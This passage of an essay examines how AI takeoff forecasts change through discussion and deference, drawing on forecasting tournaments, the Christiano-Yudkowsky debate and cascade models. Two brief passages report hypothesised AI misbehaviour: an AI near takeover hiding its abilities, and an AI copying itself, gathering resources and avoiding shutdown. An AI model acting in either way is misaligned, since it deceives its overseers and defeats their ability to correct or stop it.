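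Recent experiments make the advantage look less certain. Exchanging numbers improved the average in 61% of the earlier cases and 45% of the new ones. These exchanges are close to a Delphi process without the written reasons. If the benefit comes from working through a problem together, as Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found, those experiments left out the more useful half of the method. They are weak evidence against a full Delphi process and fairly strong evidence against circulating only a spreadsheet of everyone's probabilities.

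The details of the feedback may matter less than expected. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* that accuracy improved by similar amounts whether people saw all the other estimates or only their average. Extra rounds of feedback may also add little. In one game described in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, the median error on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and only to 9.8 after the second.

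Delphi also has trouble with questions that invite an attractive wrong answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of the method on such questions and found that groups could easily settle on the wrong answer, even though careful reasoning would have led to the right one. Participants who first answered that they weren't sure learned more than those who began with a confident mistake. A Delphi panel on takeoff could also let people answer that they aren't sure, so that someone who has never thought about returns to research doesn't have to invent a probability that the others will then move towards.

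Whatever version a panel uses, the coordinator should publish the first-round answers along with the final ones. If Ana and Ben finish at 31% and 39%, a reader who sees only those numbers can't tell that they started 50 points apart. Asking them again separately a few months later would show how much of the agreement lasted.

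## What happened when forecasters discussed AI, and how to tell drift from learning

Ana and Ben started 50 points apart and finished eight points apart. They may have learned from each other, or they may have drifted, meaning their estimates moved further than any new evidence or argument can account for. Since no takeoff has shown which estimates were better, telling drift from learning requires looking at how the estimates moved and what reasons people gave.

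### Movement a forecaster can predict

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a takeoff of under a year. She is about to spend a weekend with people who expect a fast takeoff, and she predicts that she will come home saying 30%. If she expects to hear good reasons for 30%, knowing that such reasons exist is already a reason to say 30% before she leaves. But if she expects the group to raise her estimate whether or not a fast takeoff is likely, she should stay at 20% and distrust the group's effect on her.

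In general, today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Yudkowsky called this "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 blog post. The rule still lets her expect to change her mind. She might see a one-in-four chance that the weekend will move her to 35% and a three-in-four chance that it will move her to 15%. The average is 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15%, or 20%, so she can coherently say that her estimate will probably fall, though she can't expect it to fall on average.

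The rule doesn't apply to medians, which matters because AI forecasters mostly publish median dates. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036 has a median at the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without AGI, her median moves to the middle of 2032. She knew from the start that this shift had a 90% chance of happening, but she was right not to make it in advance.

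### A test that needs no outcome

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a test from the same rule. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

On average, a coherent forecaster's movement equals the fall in her uncertainty. If p is her probability today and q her probability tomorrow, her movement is (q − p)², and her uncertainty is p − p² today and q − q² tomorrow. The expected fall in uncertainty is therefore p − p² minus the average of q − q². Since q averages p, this equals the average of q² minus p², which is also the average of (q − p)².

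For the weekend above, the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.15² + 0.75 × 0.05², or 0.0075. Her uncertainty starts at 0.16 and ends at either 0.2275 or 0.1275, which average 0.1525 using the same weights. The expected fall in her uncertainty is therefore also 0.0075.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate moves between 30% and 40% six times and ends at 30%, where it began. Each change adds 0.01 to her total movement, which reaches 0.06 with no net fall in uncertainty. This looks like a reaction to noise, but she may have received six real pieces of evidence that happened to cancel out. A single path proves little because movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. A coherent forecaster who starts at 30% should expect 0.21 of movement in total before she learns the answer, which is enough for 21 changes of ten points. The same pattern across hundreds of questions would be much harder to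 attribute to chance. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to large sets of forecasts by individuals, algorithms and markets.

The test can't show whether the earlier or later estimate was the bad one. People who repeatedly say 95% and come down to 80% after talking to a group will fail the test because their uncertainty rises each time, but they may have been overconfident at first and sensible afterwards.

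Someone can also pass the test without learning anything. A person who goes from 50% to 95% because all her friends are certain has moved 0.2025, and her uncertainty has fallen by the same amount. Any single move from 50% passes this way. The test is therefore most useful for people who have recorded a long series of probabilities on many questions, and nobody has such a record on takeoff speed.

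### Four months of paid persuasion

The largest organised attempt to get AI forecasters to persuade each other was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They first worked alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read what other teams had written.

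The two groups hardly converged, whereas the strangers in the laboratory experiments had moved towards each other within minutes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

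These forecasts concerned AI risk. The tournament question closest to takeoff was whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% and the experts' was 19%. This question doesn't distinguish slow from fast takeoff as Christiano defines them, because output grows by about 19% a year in a slow takeoff and by more in a fast one. Somebody certain of either would have answered close to 100%.

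Forecasts on the growth question do show some instability. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave the event a 2.75% chance of happening by 2100. In a later survey, the median was 3.75% for the same event by 2070. These estimates are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100. A change in who answered doesn't explain the difference, since the superforecasters who took the survey had the same 2.75% median in the tournament. Either they had raised their estimates by at least a point, which is more than a third of the original figure, or they didn't hold these small probabilities firmly enough to keep them consistent.

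All these people stopped revising on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Sceptics and worriers

The institute then tried a more direct method with a smaller group. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, half were worried about AI and half, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical.

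Neither camp moved substantially towards the other. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The organisers found moderate evidence against two explanations, that participants hadn't tried hard enough and that they hadn't understood each other. Different expectations about the next few years didn't account for most of the gap either. The two camps were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, with sceptics giving 30% and worried participants 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong, and some of it seemed to come from broader differences in how the two camps see the world.

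The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap by about one point out of 20.

People can expect a gap to close without breaking the rule about predictable movement, because the rule covers only what people can predict about themselves. Suppose a worried participant is at 20%, and would go to 35% if the evaluator found such an AI and to 15% if it didn't. She gives the finding a one-in-four chance, so her expected change is zero. A sceptic who gives it a 5% chance expects her forecast to fall, on average, to 0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 15%, or 16%.

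The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts repeatedly. Because this is a repeated survey rather than a discussion, any shift between two waves mixes the effects of news in the intervening months with those of experts' second thoughts. Medians can also hide changes in individual forecasts. If three experts say 10%, 30% and 50% in one wave, and the first and last swap answers in the next, the median stays at 30% although two of the three have moved by 40 points. Even a clear shift in forecasts of when AGI will arrive doesn't show whether experts have changed their views on takeoff speed.

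### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

The most direct discussion of takeoff was the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky in late 2021, which took place in blog posts, in comments, and on a chat server.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff by his own definition, mainly because he thought somebody would build an AI that was mediocre at improving AI before anyone built one that was excellent at it, and the mediocre one would already be worth a lot of money. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until a sufficiently powerful AI killed everyone, quite possibly within seconds. He thought regulators would keep earlier systems from changing the economy much. He also thought an AI that was nearly able to take over would have reason to hide its abilities, so its progress wouldn't show up in the statistics.

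They also disagreed about whether small improvements in design lead to small improvements in what a system can do. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, almost none remain after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times the size, there are about 22,000 times as many. Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, doubted the comparison because he saw nothing in AI that corresponds to losing neutrons. He thought an AI that can keep improving itself at all is already past the threshold, and the question is how fast each round goes.

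Yudkowsky's other favourite example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, which took little evolutionary time and had enormous effects. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will select AI systems for usefulness at every stage. Yudkowsky partly accepted this but still thought the example showed that a small change in design can bring abilities in many fields at once.

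Since neither could persuade the other, they tried to find a bet. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI, science or technology. This proved surprisingly difficult, for a few reasons:

- Both predicted the next few years mostly by extending existing trends. Their two futures look alike until one of them ends abruptly.
- They cared about different things. Christiano was happy to forecast revenue and benchmark scores, while Yudkowsky thought that smooth lines on such graphs revealed little about when a startling new ability would appear.
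- Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to publish his own picture of the next five years. Christiano replied that if he called 20 things unlikely and two of them happened, nobody could tell whose view had done better without a rival set of numbers.

Christiano calculated how much evidence a set of bets could provide. Suppose he gives 4% to each of eight surprising events and Yudkowsky gives 12%. If none of them happens, the evidence favours Christiano by (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2 to 1. If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by 3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷, or about 1.6 to 1. Even eight clearly resolved bets would therefore leave an open-minded spectator fairly uncertain.

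### Which probabilities moved

They eventually found one question, whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The comments where they settled it are unusually good evidence about how estimates change, because both men explained most of their revisions.

Christiano began at about 1% for 2024. After a little more thought he raised this to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. He then looked up recent Olympiads, which he could have done at the start, and found that he had underestimated how often four correct answers out of six were enough for gold. He ended at about 8%. As far as one can tell from what he wrote, neither change came from Yudkowsky's estimate.

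Yudkowsky said at least 16%. After hearing Christiano's 1%, he wrote that his "second-order estimate", or all-things-considered view, had probably shifted somewhat toward Christiano's, but that this was irrelevant because they should be comparing first-order estimates. His own first-order estimate, or independent impression, hadn't changed. This is a rare published example of someone reporting deference as it happened and keeping it out of the number he gave.

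AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this at least a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1 as a forecaster of AI mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because an early medal also fits a slow takeoff. Christiano had said at the time that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive effect on the economy. Alexander couldn't work out how the bet connected to the original dispute, and recommended only a small move towards Yudkowsky if an AI won gold.

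Neither man announced a new probability of a fast takeoff. Christiano put it at about 30% in late 2021, and Alexander's summary a few months later gives his estimate as about a third, which is too close to count as a change. Yudkowsky didn't give a comparable figure.

The audience moved toward Yudkowsky's view. Forecasters on Metaculus had a question based on Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, and their probability of one fell by about four percentage points after the debate, to 69%. A reader named Rafael Harth also ran a survey with a scale from 1 (strongly agreeing with Christiano) to 9 (strongly agreeing with Yudkowsky), and the median went from 5 to 7. No takeoff data had arrived in between. Readers may have learned from the arguments, or Yudkowsky may just have written more vividly. The survey can't separate these explanations, and nobody knows whether the people who answered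 resembled those who didn't. The move from 5 to 7 also can't be converted into a probability.

### How much should revenue have moved them?

Christiano returned to the subject in 2023, when annual revenue from AI language models was roughly a billion dollars. He complained that people who expected a fast takeoff weren't changing their minds as that revenue grew. If AI short of human level will never matter much economically, its revenue has to stop growing at some point, and that view should lose some credibility each time revenue passes a possible stopping point.

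He suggested treating such a view as a probability spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over revenue ceilings from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, a range of six factors of ten. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had a yearly revenue rate of $30.4 billion, about three and a half factors of ten above the bottom. Under that view, revenue had only a 42% chance of getting that far, so the view's odds fall by a factor of about 2.4 relative to a view under which it was certain. Someone who began at 50% for a fast takeoff would drop to about 30%.

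The researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a fast takeoff, objected to having this distribution assigned to him. He thought language models weren't early versions of the dangerous kind of AI, so his view had no implications for their revenue. He pointed out that physicists don't fault the law of conservation of energy for failing to predict how quickly tritium decays.

Byrnes is right that a theory isn't at fault just because it doesn't answer a question. But he defined fast as less than two years from the time the basic workings of AGI are widely known, and by that definition the revenue of earlier systems hardly matters. It does matter under Christiano's definition, by which weaker AI could rule out a fast takeoff by doubling world output before AGI exists. Christiano also worried more generally that someone could dismiss each factor of two in the odds as too small to bother with, when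 ten of them are enough to bring a person from 99.9% down to 50%. This mistake is the opposite of drift and is just as hard to spot from outside.

Christiano said his probability that scaling up current methods would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%. He gave reasons, but the change concerned timelines and methods, and he offered no new figure for takeoff speed.

### The AI Futures Project changes its forecasts

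The AI Futures Project has the best record of dated forecast revisions and the reasons for them. Most of the publicity has been about the dates it forecasts, and in January 2026 it published a post to correct misunderstandings about how those had changed. Its takeoff forecasts have changed less, and for partly different reasons.

| Revision | Timelines | Takeoff | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
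| April to December 2025 | Model's date for full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later | Slower | Changed modelling |
| April 2026 | Automated coder about a year and a half earlier | Slightly faster for Kokotajlo | New data, and a little weight on other people's opinions |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | One change makes it slower, another faster | Changed modelling and new data |

According to the project's breakdown of the first revision, the new model's median path with Lifland's inputs reached a superhuman coder five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. One came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, another from accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and the last from revised parameters. Only 0.6 of the five years came from progress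 on METR's measure being slower than expected.

The same revision made the forecast takeoff slower, mainly because the project adopted a new way to estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves. Under the old model, the chance of a takeoff at least as fast as its median was 50% by definition. Under the new model, the chance of a takeoff that fast is 38%. This is one of the few takeoff revisions to which Augenblick and Rabin's formula can be applied. It passes exactly, with movement and the fall in uncertainty both equal to 0.0144, as any single revision starting from 50% would.

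The April 2026 revision had more to do with events. METR had published a new version of its measurements, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of tasks an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change is harder to classify, because the model's performance was new data, but a different person could have been just as impressed and kept the requirement at three years.

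The AI Futures Project also listed other people's opinions among its reasons. Some researchers at AI companies were still saying that automated research would come sooner than the project expected. The project argued that if nobody at those companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then, so the fact that some do must be a reason to believe it.

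This is a correct use of the rule about predictable movement, but it justifies changing a forecast only when the opinions are new information. These researchers had been saying the same thing for some time. If there were a 90% chance that they would repeat their forecast if it were right, and an 80% chance if it were wrong, hearing it again would raise someone's probability that it is right from 20% to 22%. The project said it gave such claims little weight, which seems right.

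In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made two changes that affect takeoff. One was to account for the time a company needs to train a new AI with a better algorithm before benefiting from it. The older version of the model assumed the benefit was immediate, which made very fast takeoffs more likely. Companies already had to do this training in April 2025, so recognizing the delay required no new data.

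The other change did come from new data. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that AI was improving at research taste faster than Lifland had assumed, so he raised two of the model's inputs. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because they were already as high as Lifland's new values, or nearly so. In December he had predicted that the following year would bring little evidence about takeoff and that disputes over modelling would matter more. He was mostly right, though the research-taste results were a partial exception.

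Lifland's takeoff forecast seems to have barely changed while his dates moved. The median in his December 2025 figures was around two years, which is also the median he gave AXRP.

### An announced change and a borrowed number

Two details in this record bear directly on the difference between drift and learning.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his forecast in one to three months. In April, his median moved earlier by more than a year. Taken literally, his December statement describes a mistake, because he could have included the expected part of the change then and waited only for the uncertain part. In his defense, he may not yet have had time to work out what the information implied, and the reasons published in April were mostly public ones. Still, anyone who used his December forecast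 and read that statement had grounds to adjust the forecast before he did.

The heading of the April update is better because it refers to the authors' earlier promise to revise "in both directions". Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to about 2030 and then part of the way back. A forecaster whose revisions always go the same way has more to explain than one who sometimes reverses, even though reversals can look like indecision.

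In the August update, Kokotajlo says how much he deferred to other forecasters. The project now forecasts the automated coder partly from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested that uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both felt growth was slower.

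He also estimated that uplift stood at 2 and would need to reach 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. That is 15 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one, so in the simple version of the model deference delays the automated coder by about six months. A reader who thinks Kokotajlo should have trusted the surveys can subtract those six months. Few forecasters let readers make this kind of adjustment, and he did so for an input to timelines, not for takeoff.

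Kokotajlo was also struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and task length all gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He called the methods independent because he had guessed the inputs without doing the calculations in his head. But he chose all the inputs himself, and he already had a well-known opinion about the answer. The project conceded that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before settling his uplift inputs.

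### Accounts of changing one's mind about takeoff

Very few people have described how a conversation changed their own estimate of takeoff speed. Alexander comes close, writing that Christiano convinced him not to put much weight on the comparison with chimpanzees. He declared Christiano the winner overall but acknowledged that readers had moved towards Yudkowsky. He named the argument that moved him, as one would hope if he had learned something, but he gave no probability before or after.

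One commenter in the 2023 discussion claimed that Yudkowsky had moved towards Christiano's position over about ten years without acknowledging it. That may be true, but there are no dated probabilities to check it against.

Another small example shows that estimates can move without any discussion. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, a reader placed their own forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. They later corrected this, saying that on closer examination they were close to Lifland on both main milestones. They expected an automated coder slightly sooner than he did and AI better than all human experts slightly later. The commenter attributed the change mostly to thinking more carefully and admitted that their views weren't very stable. The longer gap between their dates suggests a somewhat slower takeoff than Lifland's, though the commenter may not have intended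 to forecast takeoff speed.

If a person's estimate can shift this much on a second look, a shift of the same size after a workshop is weak evidence that they learned anything there. None of these accounts gives a person's takeoff probability before a conversation, right after it and again months later.

To check whether an argument changed her estimate, a forecaster can also write the argument down, leave out who believes it, and show it to people who weren't in the discussion. If their estimates move about as far as hers did, the argument probably caused the change. If their estimates barely move, she should ask how much the people around her influenced hers.

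## Circular deference, and which number to report and act on

The people who influence a forecaster usually listen to other forecasters too, some of whom may have listened to her. If they all move their estimates toward each other's without saying so, they can create a deference cascade, in which agreement grows although nobody has found new evidence. The people involved may not notice, because each move can be reasonable.

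### How a cascade starts

Economists showed in the early 1990s that this can happen even if everyone is rational. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour. Each person has a private piece of evidence and can see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence they had.

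To apply this to takeoff, suppose several analysts must each announce "fast" or "slow". The two outcomes are equally likely at the outset. Each has done separate research, which points to the right answer 70% of the time.

1. Dora speaks first and has only her own research to go on. It points to a fast takeoff, so she says "fast".
2. Emil can tell from Dora's answer what she found. If his research also points to fast, he says "fast". If it points to slow, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says "fast".
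3. Farah knows that Dora found evidence for fast and that Emil probably did. Together, their answers make a fast takeoff about 75% likely. If her own research points to slow, that only brings the figure down to 57%, so she says "fast" anyway.
4. The fourth analyst knows that Farah would have said "fast" whatever she had found, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in, and he says "fast" too. So does everyone after him.

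When a hundred analysts have said "fast", their answers still justify only 75% confidence, because 98 of them added no information. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, if each person's evidence is right with probability p, the chance that a cascade settles on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

This probability is 63% for p = 60% and 75% for p = 70%, so even in the second case everyone ends up wrong one time in four. If the analysts had published their findings as well as their verdicts, a hundred of them would almost certainly have reached the right answer. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is below one in a thousand.

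Farah answers "fast" because it is the answer most likely to be right given what she knows, not because she is lazy or conformist. But by giving that answer she withholds her finding from everyone who comes later, and she bears none of the resulting harm.

A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If Dora's research is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Emil should follow her even when his own research gives a different answer, and so should everybody after him. The group is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call people like Dora fashion leaders. They mention that the most junior judges voted first in the ancient Hebrew high court, as they still do in US Navy courts, which stops them from following senior judges.

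Cascades are also fragile. Suppose somebody publishes a study that is as reliable as one analyst's research and points to a slow takeoff. The public evidence for "fast" drops from 75% to 57%, and the next analyst whose own research points to slow will say "slow". One ordinary study can overturn a consensus of a hundred endorsements because they rested on so little evidence.

Bikhchandani and colleagues collect cases in which people seem to behave like this. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had. In field experiments, professional traders in Chicago followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information.

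### Why reporting probabilities only partly helps

Takeoff forecasters usually give a probability instead of a one-word verdict, which makes a complete cascade much less likely. If Dora had said 70% and Emil's research had contradicted hers, he would have said 50%, and Farah could have worked out what he found. As long as each person's answer changes at least slightly with their evidence, later forecasters can learn from that evidence.

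The problem returns when people report round numbers. Suppose they can answer only 0%, 50% or 100%, and the penalty is the squared error. Someone whose evidence is right 70% of the time expects a penalty of 0.30 if she follows it and 0.25 if she says 50%. She therefore says 50% whatever her evidence shows, and so does everyone after her. When the evidence is right only 51% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that 49 evenly spaced options work no better than three. Evidence about takeoff is weak, so forecasters who round to the nearest ten percentage points may be hiding most of what they learned.

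The bigger problem is that a listener can interpret a probability correctly only if she knows how the speaker arrived at it. Everyone in the model knows who spoke in what order, but nobody knows this in a small field where people read the same few reports and talk at the same conferences.

People can mistake copied estimates for new evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, and a modeller's report justifies 25%. A reader repeats the 25%, and a third person mistakes the two figures for independent findings and says 50%. A fourth treats all three figures as independent findings and arrives at 90%, although the report is still the only evidence.

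Averaging can't push an estimate that far, but it can still give people's views the wrong weights. If Dora's own reasoning gives 10% and Emil's gives 50%, Dora might average the two and report 30%. If Emil then averages his 50% with her 30%, he gets 40%. He thinks he has weighted their views equally, but his own view gets three-quarters of the weight, because Dora's 30% already gave it half.

### Whom people said they deferred to

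In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke (2022) worried that circular deference was affecting forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. Many people could name a median year, but Clarke suspected that few had worked it out for themselves. People might be treating each other's views as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

A reader replied that in 2018, more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to pass some threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The reader traced a couple of these chains back to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but anyone who counted these opinions as independent forecasts would have been much too confident in the prediction.

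Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related forum LessWrong to name the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, and 91 replied. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the top two answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own independent impression, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anybody below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall picture.

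Clarke and McCaffary put those five people in three clusters. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano shared one because their views rested on similar assumptions and arguments. Yudkowsky was in another with his research institute, and Kokotajlo was in a third by himself. A respondent who deferred to Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have thought she was getting three independent opinions when she was mostly relying on one line of reasoning.

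The survey is four years old and had serious limits from the start. Anybody could respond, so the 91 respondents may not resemble other forum users, let alone the people who make decisions about AI. The survey recorded whom they deferred to but not how much. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how closely someone has to examine an argument before a view counts as their own.

Respondents probably overstated their independence, since having one's own view is admired on these forums. One respondent couldn't remember their answer but thought they might well have claimed a view of their own. They said that they actually had confusion, some objections to other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Another reader suspected that some of the less frequently named people deferred to the famous ones, in which case the survey missed some of the deference.

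Cotra has since written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and to engineers at Redwood and METR, because they have more hands-on experience with the best AI systems. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland in August 2026 when setting an input to his timelines forecast. So two of the people respondents named most often in 2022 now share a source, and someone who still defers to both counts part of Greenblatt's opinion twice.

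Nobody seems to have run a similar survey on takeoff speed. Few estimates have been published, so there are probably even fewer original sources than for timelines.

### What to report

The forecaster who reached 10% by her own reasoning and 20% after considering other people's views has to decide which number to publish if she wants to avoid adding to a cascade.

If she publishes only the 20%, she tells people what she believes and would bet on, which is what most of them want to know when they ask how likely something is. If other people know things she doesn't, it is also the more accurate number. But her listeners can't tell how much of the 20% comes from her own reasoning. Clarke expected that if most people report this way, they will become too confident because they think they have more evidence than they do, a community will start to believe it has settled the question, and groups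 of friends will converge on the same estimate for no good reason. People who don't say how they defer can also avoid checking whether their method makes sense.

If she publishes only the 10%, she adds something new instead of repeating other people's opinions back to them. But anyone who plans around it will be using a number she thinks is too low. Her listeners may also overestimate how independent the number is. One reader of Clarke's post pointed out that when a respected person says AI is some number of years away for technical reasons, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they were really deferring to the person. The reasons are also likely to be one-sided, since people seldom volunteer the best arguments against their own view.

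Greenblatt's practice falls between the two. In a comment on *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He said he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to what he would think without deferring, to avoid deference cascades. Taking other people's views into account would make his distribution a bit wider and his median a bit later, and would also raise his probability of very early dates. He thought these differences were small, and he found it hard to separate his own view from the one that included deference because he had formed his own by talking to so many people.

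His explanation is more than most forecasters offer. But a number "somewhat closer" to his independent impression mixes that impression with his best guess after deferring to others, in unknown proportions. Someone pooling forecasts can't remove the deference from it, and someone planning around it doesn't quite get his best guess. This matters little if the gap between the impression and the best guess is as small as he thinks, but it would matter a lot for a forecaster whose two numbers are 10% and 20%.

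She can also publish both numbers and label them, though this takes more work and may sound evasive to someone who wanted one answer. Journalists will tend to quote the more dramatic number and leave out the label. Still, publishing both lets readers choose which to use, since they can't work out the 10% from the 20% alone. Few people publish takeoff estimates, so each one has a lot of influence, and the extra sentence seems worth writing.

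People without a view of their own can be just as clear. Clarke's suggestions include saying that they simply defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most, or that they have no independent view and don't know whom to defer to. For takeoff, a person might say, "I put my own guesses into the AI Futures Project's model for half an hour and got 25%, but I haven't checked its assumptions." A listener then knows not to count the 25% as independent of the project's own estimate.

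### Who needs which number

A policymaker deciding whether to prepare for a takeoff of under a year needs the forecaster's all-things-considered view, the 20%, because she has to act and can't repeat the research. If she has only one adviser, an independent impression would leave out what the adviser learned from other people's conclusions.

Most policymakers have several advisers, though, and combining their answers is a form of pooling. Suppose four of five advisers would say 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% on their own, and the fifth, a famous one, says 60%. The average is 24%. If the first four each move halfway toward the famous adviser before they report, they say 35%, 35%, 40% and 40%, and the average rises to 42%. The famous adviser then has three-fifths of the weight, while the policymaker thinks each adviser has a fifth. Anyone who pools forecasts should therefore ask for independent impressions,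 along with a list of the reports and people behind each one, and defer only once, at the end.

A fellow modeller wants the 10%, the output of the forecaster's spreadsheet, the inputs she chose and her reasons for departing from the result. He has little use for the 20%. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 essay, points out that people who borrow an opinion don't get the details that produced it, so they don't know how to revise it. If a new experiment shows that AI is getting better at choosing research directions, a forecaster with her own model can change an input, but someone who copied her number has to wait until she announces a new one.

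The same essay warns that people who defer have less reason to look for information, because they will adopt somebody else's view whatever they find. Similarly, in models by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people eventually stop acquiring private evidence and just follow the others if acquiring it takes even a little effort or money. A takeoff model can take months to build, so this is a danger in a field that rewards people only for being close to the consensus.

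### Believing and acting

Some people accept that deferring makes their beliefs more accurate but think it leads to bad decisions. One participant in an online discussion of deference argued for this with an example. Someone thinks her new plan has a 90% chance of working and would earn $1,000 if it did. Experts think it has a 10% chance of working and would earn only $100. She gives the two views equal weight.

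| | Chance of success | Earnings if it succeeds | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her view | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |
| The experts' view | 10% | $100 | $10 |
| Averaging chances and earnings separately | 50% | $550 | $275 |
| Averaging the two whole views | 50% | $910 | $455 |

At a cost of $400, she will reject the plan if she averages the chances and the earnings separately, but try it if she averages the two whole views, which gives $455. The participant thought $455 was the better answer and concluded that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions.

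The example supports $455 but not the conclusion. Her all-things-considered chance of success is 50% in both calculations. The $550 is wrong because it ignores that success would be evidence about who was right. The plan is nine times as likely to work if her view is correct, so if it works, there is a 90% chance that she was right and would earn $1,000. Her expected earnings in that case are 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100, or $910, and multiplying by the 50% chance of success gives $455.

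Another participant made a similar reply with a different example. An object sticking out of the ground might be a treasure chest or a boulder. A chest would be more valuable and easier to dig up, so a sensible digger estimates the chance of digging the object up separately for each case. Nobody thinks this is a reason to stop using ordinary probabilities.

Disagreement about payoffs can also make a plan look worse. If the experts think failure would cost $1,000, while she thinks it would cost nothing, they value the plan at minus $890, and the average of their valuation and hers falls from $455 to $5. A third participant gave the example of a pilot considering a landing method that 99% of pilots reject. The pilot might gain very little by being right compared with what they would lose by being wrong.

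For takeoff, the payoff is how much good a given effort would do in each scenario. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this "leverage" and recommends estimating it separately from the scenario's probability. Suppose an hour of emergency planning does six units of good if takeoff lasts under a year and none otherwise, while an hour of longer-term research does one unit if takeoff is slower and none otherwise.

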